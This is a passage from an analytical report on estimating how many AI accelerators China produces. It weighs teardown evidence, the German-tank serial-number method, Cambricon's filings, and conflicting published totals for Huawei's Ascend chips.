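US export controls bar TSMC from making these chips for Huawei. Sources told Reuters that the order came through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose TSMC-made chip matched the die in the 910B (The Japan Times, 2025). Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips of that design and that they had probably ended up with Huawei. US export rules allow fines of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, and the sources said TSMC could be fined more than $1 billion.

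SemiAnalysis gives a figure of 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 910Bs with one die each and 1.05 million 910Cs with two, if none are lost in packaging. Government officials gave CSIS a lower figure, more than 2 million, and said that Huawei had all of them.

The money involved gives a rough check on the number of chips. SemiAnalysis says that Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through Sophgo. A maximum fine of $1 billion also implies at least $500 million of sales, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* treats the fine as a clue to the chip count. But the two $500 million figures may not be independent, since an analyst could have derived either from the other.

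At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, which hold 4 million dies of the 910B's size. Huawei would get 2.9 million working dies at a 73% yield and 2 million at a 50% yield. Both yields are plausible for TSMC, so the $500 million figure is consistent with both estimates.

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected these dies to last until about June 2026, but Huawei may have other ways of getting dies from TSMC. SemiAnalysis mentions a rumour that wafers were still reaching Huawei through another company, but could not verify it. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC also made Huawei's server processors and the switch chips that connect its accelerators. That would leave SMIC more capacity for accelerator dies, which would help Ascend production even if TSMC made no more of those dies.

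New US rules make it harder to use front companies. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reports that foundries can no longer rely on a customer's own specifications to judge how powerful a chip is. Chip designers must now prove that their products comply.

### Counting the same chips twice

Because some Ascends contain TSMC dies, the total for "Huawei chips" differs from the total for "chips made in China". Patel and colleagues estimate how many Ascends Huawei shipped, counting chips with dies from either foundry. The next table shows how many logic dies those shipments needed, assuming that all the chips shipped in 2024 were 910Bs, that the 2025 shipments other than 910Cs were also 910Bs, and that 80% of packages worked.

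| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascends shipped | 507,000 | 805,000 | 1.31 million |
| Logic dies inside them | 507,000 | 1.46 million | 1.97 million |
| Logic dies used, including packaging losses | 634,000 | 1.82 million | 2.46 million |

TSMC's 2.9 million dies would have covered all of this, so none of the Ascends shipped in those two years may have contained a logic die made in China. SMIC could have supplied nearly all the dies for 2025's shipments, because Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2.5 million Ascend dies that year. The shipment figures alone can't show which foundry's dies Huawei used, but the teardowns suggest that most came from TSMC.

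An analyst could easily count these chips twice. By SemiAnalysis's split, the TSMC dies would make 1.85 million accelerators, while Patel and colleagues count 1.31 million shipped. Treating the first figure as imports and the second as domestic production would give a sum of 3.16 million chips, about 2.4 times the correct shipment total of 1.31 million. Any unused dies should be counted separately as stock.

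Analysts can make the same mistake when they add up computing power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the TSMC dies at about 3 million, which give China the equivalent of roughly 1 million Nvidia H100s. The figures used earlier give a similar total. Three million dies make 1.5 million packages, of which 1.2 million work, and at 0.8 H100-equivalents each, these total about 960,000. But many of these chips are already included in estimates of Huawei's output, so adding RAND's million to those estimates would count them twice.

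Agreement between published totals can also mislead. Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 Huawei Ascend chips for 2025 is close to Patel and colleagues' 805,000, but Epoch AI bases its Huawei volumes on other analysts' estimates, so the two figures are hardly independent. Neither total measures how many chips China could make without foreign parts.

Production forecasts give a rough minimum for the number of dies SMIC will have supplied by the end of 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 910Cs in 2026, which would take about 1.08 million dies on top of the 2.46 million already used, for a total of about 3.5 million. If TSMC supplied 2.9 million of these, SMIC would have to supply at least 600,000. If TSMC supplied only 2 million, SMIC's minimum would be about 1.5 million.

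### The Kirin 9030 and the Ascend 950

Teardowns have also shown what SMIC can make itself. When Huawei released the Kirin 9030 phone processor in late 2025, observers disagreed about whether SMIC had made it with a 5nm process, a 6nm process or an improved version of N+2, and SMIC had published no roadmap that could settle the question. TechInsights measured the chip's structures and found that the process was N+3.

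A later study, TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, reconstructs how SMIC makes the chip, including the complete set of lithography masks and the type of patterning on each layer. An analyst could use the mask set to count the immersion exposures per wafer instead of guessing, which would improve the estimates based on scanners.

In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights doubts that N+3 is suitable for large AI chips, arguing that the limits of deep-ultraviolet lithography and the newness of the process will lead to low yields on dies much larger than a phone processor. It adds that China might continue anyway out of national pride, without commercial success. The argument is mainly about cost, since a government willing to pay for many failed dies can still get working chips.

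Huawei seems to be going ahead. Epoch AI says that SMIC makes the compute dies of the Ascend 950 on N+3, and that the 950PR was in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, around the time TechInsights published its doubts. Both accounts can be true if yields are low. Huawei also made the 950's dies smaller than the 910C's, which weakens the objection. But each die is about 400 mm², still nearly three times the size of the Kirin 9030, so a teardown of the phone chip can't show how well N+3 works for the 950.

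Opening a 950 would test Epoch AI's assumptions about the chip's process and memory. Epoch AI bases its view of the 950PR's memory partly on a purported image of the chip, in which the memory modules sit too far from the compute dies to be HBM. Cutting the chip open would provide much stronger evidence, but it would not reveal the yield.

Identifying the process used to make a chip also no longer identifies the factory. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction. If both companies use these processes, a laboratory that finds N+3 features in an Ascend chip may be unable to tell which company made it.

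### What a few samples can show

One teardown is enough to prove that something exists. A single 910C with a TSMC die proves that Huawei obtained such dies, and a single working Kirin 9030 proves that SMIC can make a working chip on N+3. Estimating what share of chips contain a given foundry's dies takes many more samples. If a fifth of all Ascends contained SMIC dies, a random sample of five chips would include no SMIC dies 33% of the time. With ten chips, the chance would still be 11%.

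The samples are also not random, because laboratories get the chips that someone is willing to sell them, and these may come from the same batch or reseller. Chips in a state-run data centre are much less likely to reach a laboratory in Canada. Newer chips may also take longer to reach the resale market, so if Huawei switched from TSMC's dies to SMIC's, teardowns would probably show the change late. The results for the 910B and 910C are good evidence about the chips Huawei sold up to mid-2025, but weaker evidence about 2026.

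Even a perfect estimate of the share of Ascends with TSMC dies would not give the number of chips. If the share were 90%, Huawei might have made 100,000 chips or a million.

### Estimating a total from serial numbers

Serial numbers can give a total from a small sample. Suppose that a factory numbers its products 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that an outsider sees a few of them at random. The highest number in the sample is a minimum for the total. The true total is probably somewhat higher, and the average gap between the numbers in the sample is a good guess at how much higher. If *k* is the number of items in the sample and *m* is the highest serial number, the estimate is

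*total ≈ m + m/k − 1*

Statistical Consultants Ltd gives an example with ten captured tanks, numbered 4, 12, 117, 122, 167, 168, 173, 204, 229 and 232. Adding the average gap, 232/10 − 1 or about 22, to the highest number, 232, gives an estimate of 254. The true total was 255. The typical error with ten tanks is about 9%, or 23 tanks, so this sample was lucky. In Scientific American's example, 15 numbers with a maximum of 242 give an estimate of 257, and the true total was 271.

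The method's percentage error depends almost entirely on sample size. Ten accelerators would give the total to within about 9%, whether Huawei had made 10,000 or a million, and five would give it to within about 17%. Published totals for Ascend production in 2025 differ by a factor of four, so even five good serial numbers would greatly improve the estimate.

### The wartime estimates

In early 1943, analysts at the American embassy in London began collecting markings from captured German equipment. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, later compared the results with records from the German armaments ministry.

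| | Estimate from markings | German records | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks per month, June 1940 | 169 | 122 | +39% |
| Tanks per month, June 1941 | 244 | 271 | −10% |
| Tanks per month, August 1942 | 327 | 342 | −4% |
| Tyres per month, early 1943 | 175,500 | 186,100 | −6% |
| Trucks, 1942 | 97,300 | 79,827 | +22% |
| V-2 rockets, up to mid-September 1944 | at least 670 | 1,900 | −65% |
| V-2 rockets, mid-January to mid-February 1945 | 700 | 700 | 0% |

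The record for tyres compares an estimate for the first quarter of 1943 with the average for the whole year. Other Allied methods had been far less accurate, with estimates of 1,000 tanks a month in June 1940, about eight times the true figure, and 900,000 to 1.2 million tyres a month.

The analysts rarely had a single continuous series of serial numbers. The Germans assigned tank numbers in blocks of 100 and left the rest of a block unused when they changed the model, so the simple formula would have counted tanks that never existed. More of the numbers than expected fell in the lower part of each block. For the Mark II, 75% fell in the lower half. The analysts used this pattern to estimate how much of each block the factories had filled.

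The analysts also used numbers on parts. To estimate production of the Panther tank, they examined the wheels of just two captured tanks, whose rubber tyres carried the numbers of the moulds used to make them. The highest of about 20 numbers from one manufacturer was 77, so the analysts estimated that it had 80 moulds. British manufacturers told them how many wheels a mould could produce, and from this they estimated that 270 Panthers were made in February 1944, compared with a true figure of 276.

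### Serial numbers on accelerators

Accelerators have serial numbers for some of the same reasons that wartime tanks did, such as tracing faults and managing repairs. An outsider could sometimes get these numbers without opening the chip, from photographs in resale listings, repair records or a server's management software. Most of the tank numbers likewise came from captured documents rather than the tanks themselves.

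Epoch AI does not use serial numbers in its estimates for Huawei. To use them, an analyst would first have to find a sequence. Huawei might number each factory's output separately, skip numbers between product versions or start a series at an arbitrary value. The Germans numbered early experimental V-2 rockets in a separate series and used up many of them in tests. The first estimate was 65% too low because it left these rockets out.

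The analyst would also need a representative sample. The wartime estimates of assault guns for 1942 and 1943 were 71% and 62% too low, largely because field collectors had neglected to record the guns' markings. The newest accelerators may be in data centres that no outsider can enter. If the sample includes only chips sold before June, the highest serial number will reflect production up to about June, and the estimate for the whole year will be too low.

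An estimate from serial numbers also depends on which object carries them. In 1944 the analysts used numbers on components of the V-1 flying bomb to estimate that 18,000 bombs were produced in June and July. The true figure was probably no more than 6,000, because a shortage of sheet metal had held up final assembly while the component makers kept working. Huawei could similarly have logic dies waiting for HBM. Estimating its supply of finished chips would then require numbers from finished packages, because an estimate from die numbers would include dies that had not yet been packaged.

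A manufacturer can easily prevent such estimates by using random serial numbers. If Huawei gave each chip a random 12-digit number, the highest number in a sample of ten would be around 900 billion, and the formula would give a total of about a trillion chips. Huawei could keep a private list linking each number to a factory and date, so it would still have the information it needs for repairs.

If serial numbers are random, an outsider who can get two separate lists of chips can still estimate the total in a different way. Suppose one list has 10,000 numbers from sales records, another has 5,000 from a repair centre, and 50 numbers appear on both. The repair list contains 1 in 200 of the chips on the sales list. If it contains the same share of all chips, the total is 200 × 5,000, or 1 million. But this method requires thousands of serial numbers instead of ten, and the estimate is wrong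 if chips on one list are more or less likely than other chips to appear on the second. An international agreement could make such estimates unnecessary by requiring manufacturers to register a unique identifier for every chip.

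## Evidence from company accounts and reported shipments

Until such a register exists, company accounts are the nearest substitute. Listed Chinese designers have to publish theirs, and those of Cambricon (寒武纪) include unit totals. Huawei has no listed shares, and the only totals for it come from analysts, officials and unnamed people quoted in the press.

### Cambricon's 110,000 accelerators

Cambricon made 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436. These totals cover the Siyuan 590, its main accelerator for data centres, but also edge chips, which are small processors that go into other devices and sell for very little. Epoch AI estimates the number of edge chips from their revenue and subtracts them:

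*accelerators sold = all units sold − (edge-chip revenue ÷ price of an edge chip)*

Epoch AI estimates the price of an edge chip from Cambricon's 2024 figures. Production grew by 409.84% in 2025 and sales by 201.57%, so Cambricon must have made about 25,000 units in 2024 and sold about 38,900. Epoch AI assumes that the 25,000 units were all Siyuan 590s and that Cambricon sold every one of them in 2024. On that assumption, the other 13,900 units sold were edge chips, which brought in 6.54 million yuan, or about 471 yuan ($65) each. At that price, the 3.39 million yuan of edge revenue in 2025 would represent about 7,200 chips, and the remaining units sold that year would be about 110,000 accelerators.

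Revenue provides a check on this figure. 寒武纪's annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), puts total revenue at 6.497 billion yuan. 环球网's news report *寒武纪2025年净利20.59亿元首度扭亏 拟分红6.32亿元* attributes about 6.476 billion of that to the cloud segment, which sells accelerators and servers built around them. Dividing cloud revenue by 110,000 gives roughly 58,800 yuan ($8,500) per accelerator. Press reports from September 2025 put the market price at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan, so the count is plausible if the largest customers get a discount.

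The 2024 step is weaker because the production figure, like the sales figure, covers every product line, so some of the 25,000 units could have been edge chips. Epoch AI's split holds only if Cambricon made no edge chips in 2024, sold 13,900 of them from old stock, and ended the year with the same number of accelerators in stock as it started with. These conditions could be nearly true if Cambricon was selling off an old product, but the unit totals don't confirm them.

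Prices suggest that Cambricon may have sold fewer than 25,000 accelerators. 寒武纪's *2024年年度报告* (2025) gives revenue of 1.174 billion yuan, nearly all from the cloud segment. Sales of 25,000 accelerators would imply an average price of about 46,600 yuan, a fifth below the 2025 price. At the 2025 price, Cambricon would have sold about 20,000, and at 80,000 yuan about 15,000.

Epoch AI suggests that the 2024 price was low because ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, got a steep discount. ByteDance is widely thought to be the customer that provided 79.1% of Cambricon's revenue that year. But Epoch AI also uses, as another check, a report that ByteDance bought about 20,000 of the chips, which fits badly with this explanation. On these figures, ByteDance paid about 46,500 yuan per chip and other customers paid about 47,000, so ByteDance got almost no discount. The reported 20,000 supports a total of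 about 25,000, as do outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000. However, these numbers are good support only if they came from orders or deliveries, and not from dividing Cambricon's revenue by an assumed price.

The 2025 count depends little on how many accelerators Cambricon sold in 2024. If it sold only 15,000 that year, it also sold 23,900 edge chips at about 274 yuan each. At the same price, it would have sold 12,400 edge chips and about 105,000 accelerators in 2025. It can't have sold more than 117,436 accelerators in 2025, because that was its total for units of all kinds. The estimate of 110,000 for 2025 is therefore probably right to within about 7%, but the true figure for 2024 could be 40% below Epoch AI's.

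The accounts also give some indication of future output. Cambricon's inventories rose from 1.774 billion to 4.944 billion yuan during 2025, as 环球网 reports, but it made only about 10,000 more units than it sold. Even at the full selling price, 10,000 accelerators would be worth about 600 million yuan, so most of the increase must be materials and unfinished chips. If the parts for one accelerator cost 25,000 yuan (an assumed figure), Cambricon had added enough for well over 100,000 more, though it may still have been short of one part, such as memory.

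Analysts can use quarterly revenue to update the count during 2026. At the 2025 average price, each billion yuan of cloud revenue represents about 17,000 accelerators. Meeting Cambricon's reported target of 500,000 accelerators for the year would bring in about 29 billion yuan, 4.5 times its 2025 revenue, so a large shortfall would be obvious in the accounts. But a change in price could make the estimate wrong. The average price rose by 26% in 2025, and another such rise would reduce the figure to 13,500 accelerators per billion yuan.

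Cambricon is also small next to Huawei. Epoch AI rates the Siyuan 590 at 0.26 H100e, so the 110,000 sold in 2025 add up to about 29,000 H100e, around 5% of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei.

### Designers with less detailed accounts

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives unit counts for nine chip designers besides Huawei, including Cambricon. The Chinese news site Laoyaoba relays the revenue reported by Hygon, which makes both ordinary processors and accelerators.

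| Designer | Chips sold or shipped | H100e | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | Estimate |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | Estimate |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | Estimate; **filing** gives 117,436 units of all kinds sold in 2025 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | Estimate; **filing** gives 2024 revenue of 9.16 billion yuan for all products |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | Estimate, to about mid-2025 |
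| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | Reported shipments to 30 June 2025 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 3,750 | Estimate, to about mid-2025 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | Estimate |
| Biren | 12,000 | 2,300 | Estimate |

ChinaTalk considers its count of domestic chips more reliable than its estimates of smuggled or rented ones, because the numbers can come from company reports. It expects prospectuses from designers preparing to list to reveal more about shipments. But its count for Cambricon, the best-documented company, is 170,000 chips. Cambricon sold about 156,000 units of all kinds in 2024 and 2025, of which about 135,000 were accelerators by the method above. Chips sold before 2024 or early in 2026 may explain why ChinaTalk's count is a quarter higher than the accelerator estimate, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about its counts for other companies.

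A company's revenue needs to be split by product before it can be used to estimate accelerator sales. Hygon, for example, also sells three series of ordinary processors for servers and workstations. Dividing its 2024 revenue by Cambricon's 2025 price gives 156,000 accelerators, almost the same as the figure in the table. The match is meaningless because the calculation assumes Hygon sold none of these processors, and because it covers one year while the table gives a running total.

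T-Head and Kunlunxin, the two largest designers in the table, belong to internet companies that run their own clouds. When Alibaba installs a T-Head chip in its own data centre, no outside customer pays for it, so the parent's accounts could be accurate without showing how many chips were made for its own use.

The nine designers together account for about 1.2 million chips, nearly as many as the 1.25 million ChinaTalk gives for Huawei. But their chips are much weaker on average, totaling about 204,000 H100e against 701,000 for Huawei's. An error in the Huawei count therefore matters far more than one in any row of the table.

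### Reported totals for Huawei in 2025

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that China could make only 200,000 advanced chips that year, according to The Wire China, a news magazine. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the figure to the Commerce Department. It also cites people familiar with Huawei's plans, who expected 300,000 to 400,000 chips.

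*Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News, puts 2025 production of the 910C alone at about 300,000 chips. It puts the whole Ascend line at up to 1 million dies. At two dies each, the 910Cs would use 600,000 of them. If the other 400,000 went into single-die 910Bs, Huawei would make up to 700,000 chips in all, the total Bernstein expected.

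The next table sets out the published figures. The last column gives the dies inside finished chips, without packaging losses.

| Source | 910B | 910C | All Ascends | Logic dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | not given | not given | at most 200,000 | at most 400,000 |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | not given | not given | 300,000 to 400,000 | at most 800,000 |
| Bloomberg | up to 400,000 (implied) | 300,000 | up to 700,000 (implied) | up to 1 million |
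| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1.05 million |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1.46 million |
| Nvidia | not given | not given | 1 million | at most 2 million |

Bloomberg and Bernstein therefore nearly agree, although their figures of 300,000 and 700,000 look far apart. SemiAnalysis's total is only 15% higher than Bernstein's, but it includes nearly twice as many 910Cs, so the two differ more in computing power than in chip count. If a 910C counts as 0.8 H100e and a 910B as about 0.34, Bernstein's mix comes to about 400,000 H100e and SemiAnalysis's to about 570,000, a difference of more than 40%.

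The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 is harder to reconcile with the others. If it covers only chips made entirely within China, it should be close to zero, because the 910B and 910C need HBM and Chinese companies were not yet making it in volume. The department may have meant chips with Chinese logic dies and foreign memory. That count would leave out chips that used Huawei's stock of TSMC dies, while SemiAnalysis's 805,000 included them.

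Even this reading leaves a large disagreement about SMIC's output. If 80% of packages work, making 200,000 910Cs takes 500,000 dies, a fifth of the 2.5 million that Patel and colleagues, writing for SemiAnalysis, expected from SMIC. Both figures could be right only if most of SMIC's dies went into storage or if the department was counting something even narrower.

All of these figures were forecasts, so their dates also matter. Huawei struggled to get 910Cs out for much of 2025, then improved output over the summer, according to Gulf News. An official who testified in June could not have known about the improvement. Huawei had also told customers it could sell them 200,000 910Cs by the end of the year, with another 100,000 reserved for its own cloud unit and possibly some state-linked projects. The department's estimate might have come from the 200,000 figure, but nobody has confirmed this.

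Huawei's statements are hard to reconcile with a total of 200,000 Ascends. If every SuperPod was full and Huawei kept up the pace Xu reported in September 2025, it would have deployed nearly 180,000 910Cs by the end of December. That would leave room for only about 20,000 910Bs and 910Cs in ordinary servers, but Bernstein expected 350,000 910Bs.

SemiAnalysis's estimate also appears in two incompatible versions. McGuire reports that the firm expected up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because of the memory shortage. Patel and colleagues give 805,000 finished chips for 2025, and about 300,000 for 2026 if no more foreign memory arrived. The lower figure may have been assigned to the wrong year or may come from an earlier forecast. An analyst who quoted both versions as separate estimates would wrongly conclude that SemiAnalysis's work supported the Commerce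 Department's number.

### Checking the totals against revenue

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*, published after the end of 2025, puts Huawei's revenue from AI processors that year at $7.5 billion. This is a press figure not backed by audited accounts, but it allows a rough version of the calculation that works for Nvidia.

| Chips sold in 2025 | Implied revenue per chip |
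|---|---|
| 200,000 | $37,500 |
| 350,000 | $21,400 |
| 700,000 | $10,700 |
| 805,000 | $9,300 |
| 1 million | $7,500 |

The first row is very unlikely. Huawei's 384-chip system costs roughly $21,000 per chip, including servers and networking. Even at that price, 200,000 chips would have brought in only $4.2 billion. So if the revenue figure is roughly right, Huawei sold more than 200,000 Ascends, regardless of where their dies were made.

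Choosing between the higher totals is harder. Cambricon got about $8,500 for a chip with a third of the 910C's peak speed, so an average of $9,300 for a mix that is four-fifths 910Cs looks low. That slightly favours Bernstein's lower count. But the revenue may leave out chips that Huawei kept. If Huawei sold only two-thirds of the 805,000 chips, the same share that Bloomberg's report gives for the 910C, the average rises to about $14,000 and the total is plausible again. Nobody outside Huawei knows how it values chips it moves to its own cloud.

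### Motives and shared sources

Nvidia's figure of 1 million comes from a report it presented to the US government in 2025, while seeking permission to sell more advanced chips in China. According to The Wire China, which reviewed the report, the company argued that Huawei's production would soar if Nvidia stayed out of the market. A high count for Huawei supported that argument, while a low count, such as the Commerce Department's, supports the view that export controls are working.

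McGuire, who helped design US chip controls as a government official, also argues for keeping them, but his argument does not depend on a low count of Huawei's chips. One of the scenarios assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei would still produce about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027. McGuire calls the 2025 figure double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published almost exactly that number three months earlier.

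Nvidia's report contained no new modelling of Huawei's output and relied on other groups, including CSIS, SemiAnalysis, Bernstein and Morgan Stanley. Its range for Huawei's 2024 sales, 200,000 to 450,000, matches the spread of estimates for the 910B that Epoch AI collected: 200,000 from the Financial Times, about 400,000 from the Chinese outlet 36kr, and 450,000 from both SemiAnalysis and Bernstein. Nvidia's range therefore adds no independent information about its rival's sales.

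The report also mixes two scopes. Its figure of 1 million covers all the chips Huawei would sell in 2025. A separate forecast is that SMIC would make more than 700,000 910Cs by the end of 2026, when production would reach 50,000 a month. Huawei could hardly sell more Ascends in 2025 than the number of 910Cs SMIC would make by the end of 2026, unless many of the chips sold were 910Bs or contained TSMC's dies. Lennart Heim told The Wire China that Huawei would have had little reason to go to TSMC if it could make that many chips at home.

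Some published estimates repeat earlier ones. Epoch AI estimates 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs for 2024, and 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs for 2025. It takes the 910C figures mainly from SemiAnalysis, whose work is more detailed than the press reports. ChinaTalk gives 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs to date, which are the sums of Epoch AI's figures for the two years, and credits Epoch AI. The 910C counts in all three sources therefore rest mainly on SemiAnalysis's estimate and do not independently confirm one another.

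This also makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 450,000 to 620,000 H100e for Huawei's 2025 output, but Bernstein's chip counts come to about 400,000 H100e, which is below that interval. Epoch AI has reasons to trust SemiAnalysis more, but a 90% interval should probably include a serious competing estimate.

### Forecasts and company statements for 2026

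Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 is for 1.5 million finished Ascend chips, while Bloomberg's is for 1.6 million dies, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. According to Gulf News, Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four. These need 1.2 million and 400,000 dies, which add up to Bloomberg's 1.6 million. The plan was therefore for 700,000 finished chips, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate.

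Huawei's product plans changed after that report. Tom's Hardware reports a target of about 750,000 for the 950PR alone, which is more than the total in the earlier plan. McGuire assumes 1 million Huawei chips in the middle scenario for 2026, half 910Cs and half 950s.

Huawei also expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, based on orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others. The Financial Times' *Huawei’s AI chip sales surge as Nvidia stalls in China* forecasts sales growth of at least 60%, and cites two people who describe large orders for the 950PR. Huawei can deliver only the chips it can make, so the $12 billion figure partly measures demand.

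Revenue of $12 billion is low for 1.5 million chips. At about $20,000 each, the 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate would bring in $6.4 billion. That leaves $5.6 billion for 750,000 950PRs and 430,000 910Cs, or under $5,000 each. This is about half the average revenue per chip in 2025, even using SemiAnalysis's high chip count, and Tom's Hardware reports that the price of the 950PR has risen by about 20%. At the 2025 averages based on Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis's totals, $12 billion corresponds to 1.1 to 1.3 million chips. Chips that Huawei keeps for itself would add to this count, but higher prices would lower it.

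In September 2026 The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), another Bloomberg report, said Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and blamed tight component supply. If every price rose by that much, revenue could grow by 60% in a year even if Huawei sold no more chips, so reaching $12 billion would not confirm any particular volume.

The best evidence from late 2026 comes from Huawei's statements about its supply. Xu told reporters on 17 September that the number of 950PRs on the market was "not very large", and that large-scale supply of SuperPods with the 950DT would begin at the end of the year or early in 2027. His remarks cast doubt on the figures of 750,000 950PRs and 320,000 950DTs. If Huawei made half of those 950PRs, all of the 430,000 910Cs and no 950DTs in volume before January, its 2026 total would be about 800,000 chips,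 no higher than SemiAnalysis's figure for 2025.

But Xu may have been comparing supply with demand. In the same session he said that Huawei's volumes would count as large-scale supply in its older businesses, but were still very small compared with what AI customers wanted. Several hundred thousand 950PRs might be "not very large" compared with that demand. Full-scale shipments were also due only in the second half of the year, so Huawei could still have had much of the production ahead of it when he spoke.

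Huawei's most definite figure is more than 1,000 SuperPods, which use the older 910C chip. Xu described them as shipped, while TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports them as deployed. Deployment can come months after shipment because the systems have to be installed. Either way, the number of SuperPods grew by about 700 in a year, and that many would hold about 270,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's figure of 430,000 for 2026 and Bloomberg's of 600,000 are both compatible with this growth, since Huawei also sells the chip in smaller servers.

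*Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported in August that buyers could no longer get the 910C. This suggests that few finished chips were unsold, so shipments should be close to production. It does not show how large either was, since the 910C could have sold out because Huawei made many but demand was higher still, or because the foreign memory it needs was running out.

Many of the first 950DTs may go to DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, which plans to install at least 160,000 of them at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026. If volume supply starts only around the turn of the year, most of DeepSeek's order will probably arrive in 2027, so adding the order to the 2026 total would include chips that had not yet been made. TechNode reports that Huawei has brought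 its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, forward to the first quarter of 2027, so the 950DT may not be Huawei's best chip for long.

Xu's claim that Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in China is of little use for counting chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said the company's share of the Chinese market fell to zero. Huawei could therefore have overtaken Nvidia's current legal sales with almost any number of chips.

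### Totals of several million "AI chips"

The total is much larger if it covers every accelerator sold legally in China. ChinaTalk attributes 2.4 million chips to Huawei and the nine other designers, and also lists about 2 million foreign accelerators that Chinese customers bought legally, 1.5 million of them Nvidia H20s. Together these make about 4.4 million "AI chips", excluding any that were smuggled.

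That total would be a poor estimate of China's own production. Nearly half of the chips are foreign products. The other 2.4 million are Chinese designs, but ChinaTalk sorts them by designer, not by factory, so they include Ascend chips with dies from TSMC.

The total also counts very different chips equally. One 910C has about as much peak computing power as five H20s or five T-Head chips. If Huawei made 100,000 more 910Cs while T-Head made 200,000 fewer chips, the number of Chinese AI chips would fall by 100,000, but their combined computing power would rise by nearly 50,000 H100e.

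## Totals inferred from installed and used computing power

An analyst can also start from the other end, with all the computing power that Chinese developers use. Subtracting the foreign part leaves the domestic part:

*domestic chips = total − legal imports − smuggled chips − chips rented abroad*

Each term is in H100-equivalents (H100e). The calculation needs no information about Huawei's sales or SMIC's yield, but any error in the total or in the three foreign terms ends up in the remainder. The remainder also includes Ascend chips with TSMC dies.

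### A total built by adding up supply

In 2026 ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimated how much computing power Chinese companies could use by adding up four sources.

| Source | Median, H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
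| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** |

Subtracting the three foreign sources from 2.8 million leaves about 0.86 million H100e. This is close to Zakaria's direct count of 0.90 million only because the total already includes that count, and the small difference comes from rounding. The subtraction provides new information only if the total comes from a different kind of evidence.

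### A total built from workloads

ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino estimated the total from the work that China's chips do. Zakaria and Corvino compared their results only after both had finished.

| Step in the demand estimate | H100e |
|---|---|
| Chips needed to run models around the clock | 237,000 |
| The same, if deployed chips are busy 55% of the time | 431,000 |
| Chips set aside for training | 128,000 |
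| Minimum installed | 558,000 |
| **Total, if 20% of all chips are working at any moment** | **2.8 million** |

The first row covers inference, or running finished models. Its largest item is business use, at 50,000 H100e. Corvino starts from OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year (a token is a fragment of a word) and about 9,000 each use more than 10 billion. If one H100e processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, as Corvino assumes, these customers need about 41,000 H100e. Corvino then adds other American providers and puts Chinese business use at 40% of the American total.

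Recommendation systems, such as the one that picks videos for Douyin, get 30,000 H100e. Government surveillance, military work and industrial systems together get 45,000, the figure Corvino trusts least. China has 600 to 700 million cameras, but much of the processing may happen on small chips outside data centres.

For training, Corvino starts with the 2.788 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and raises this by half, reasoning that Chinese labs understate their computing. Corvino then multiplies across five large developers, ten mid-sized ones and five state or military-linked ones, and adds research and other kinds of model, to reach about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips run for four months a year and are busy 80% of that time, each provides 2,336 hours, so China needs 128,000 chips for training.

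Official token counts suggest that Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens an hour is far too low. Liu Liehong, head of China's National Data Administration, put daily use at 140 trillion tokens in March 2026, according to the Fujian provincial government (2026). At that rate, this use would require 7.3 million H100e, 31 times the estimate for all inference and more than twice China's estimated total. The official count may include input text, which takes much less computing per token than the text models generate. Some of the tokens may also come from small models. If so, a trillion tokens at an American company might also need far fewer chips than Corvino assumes.

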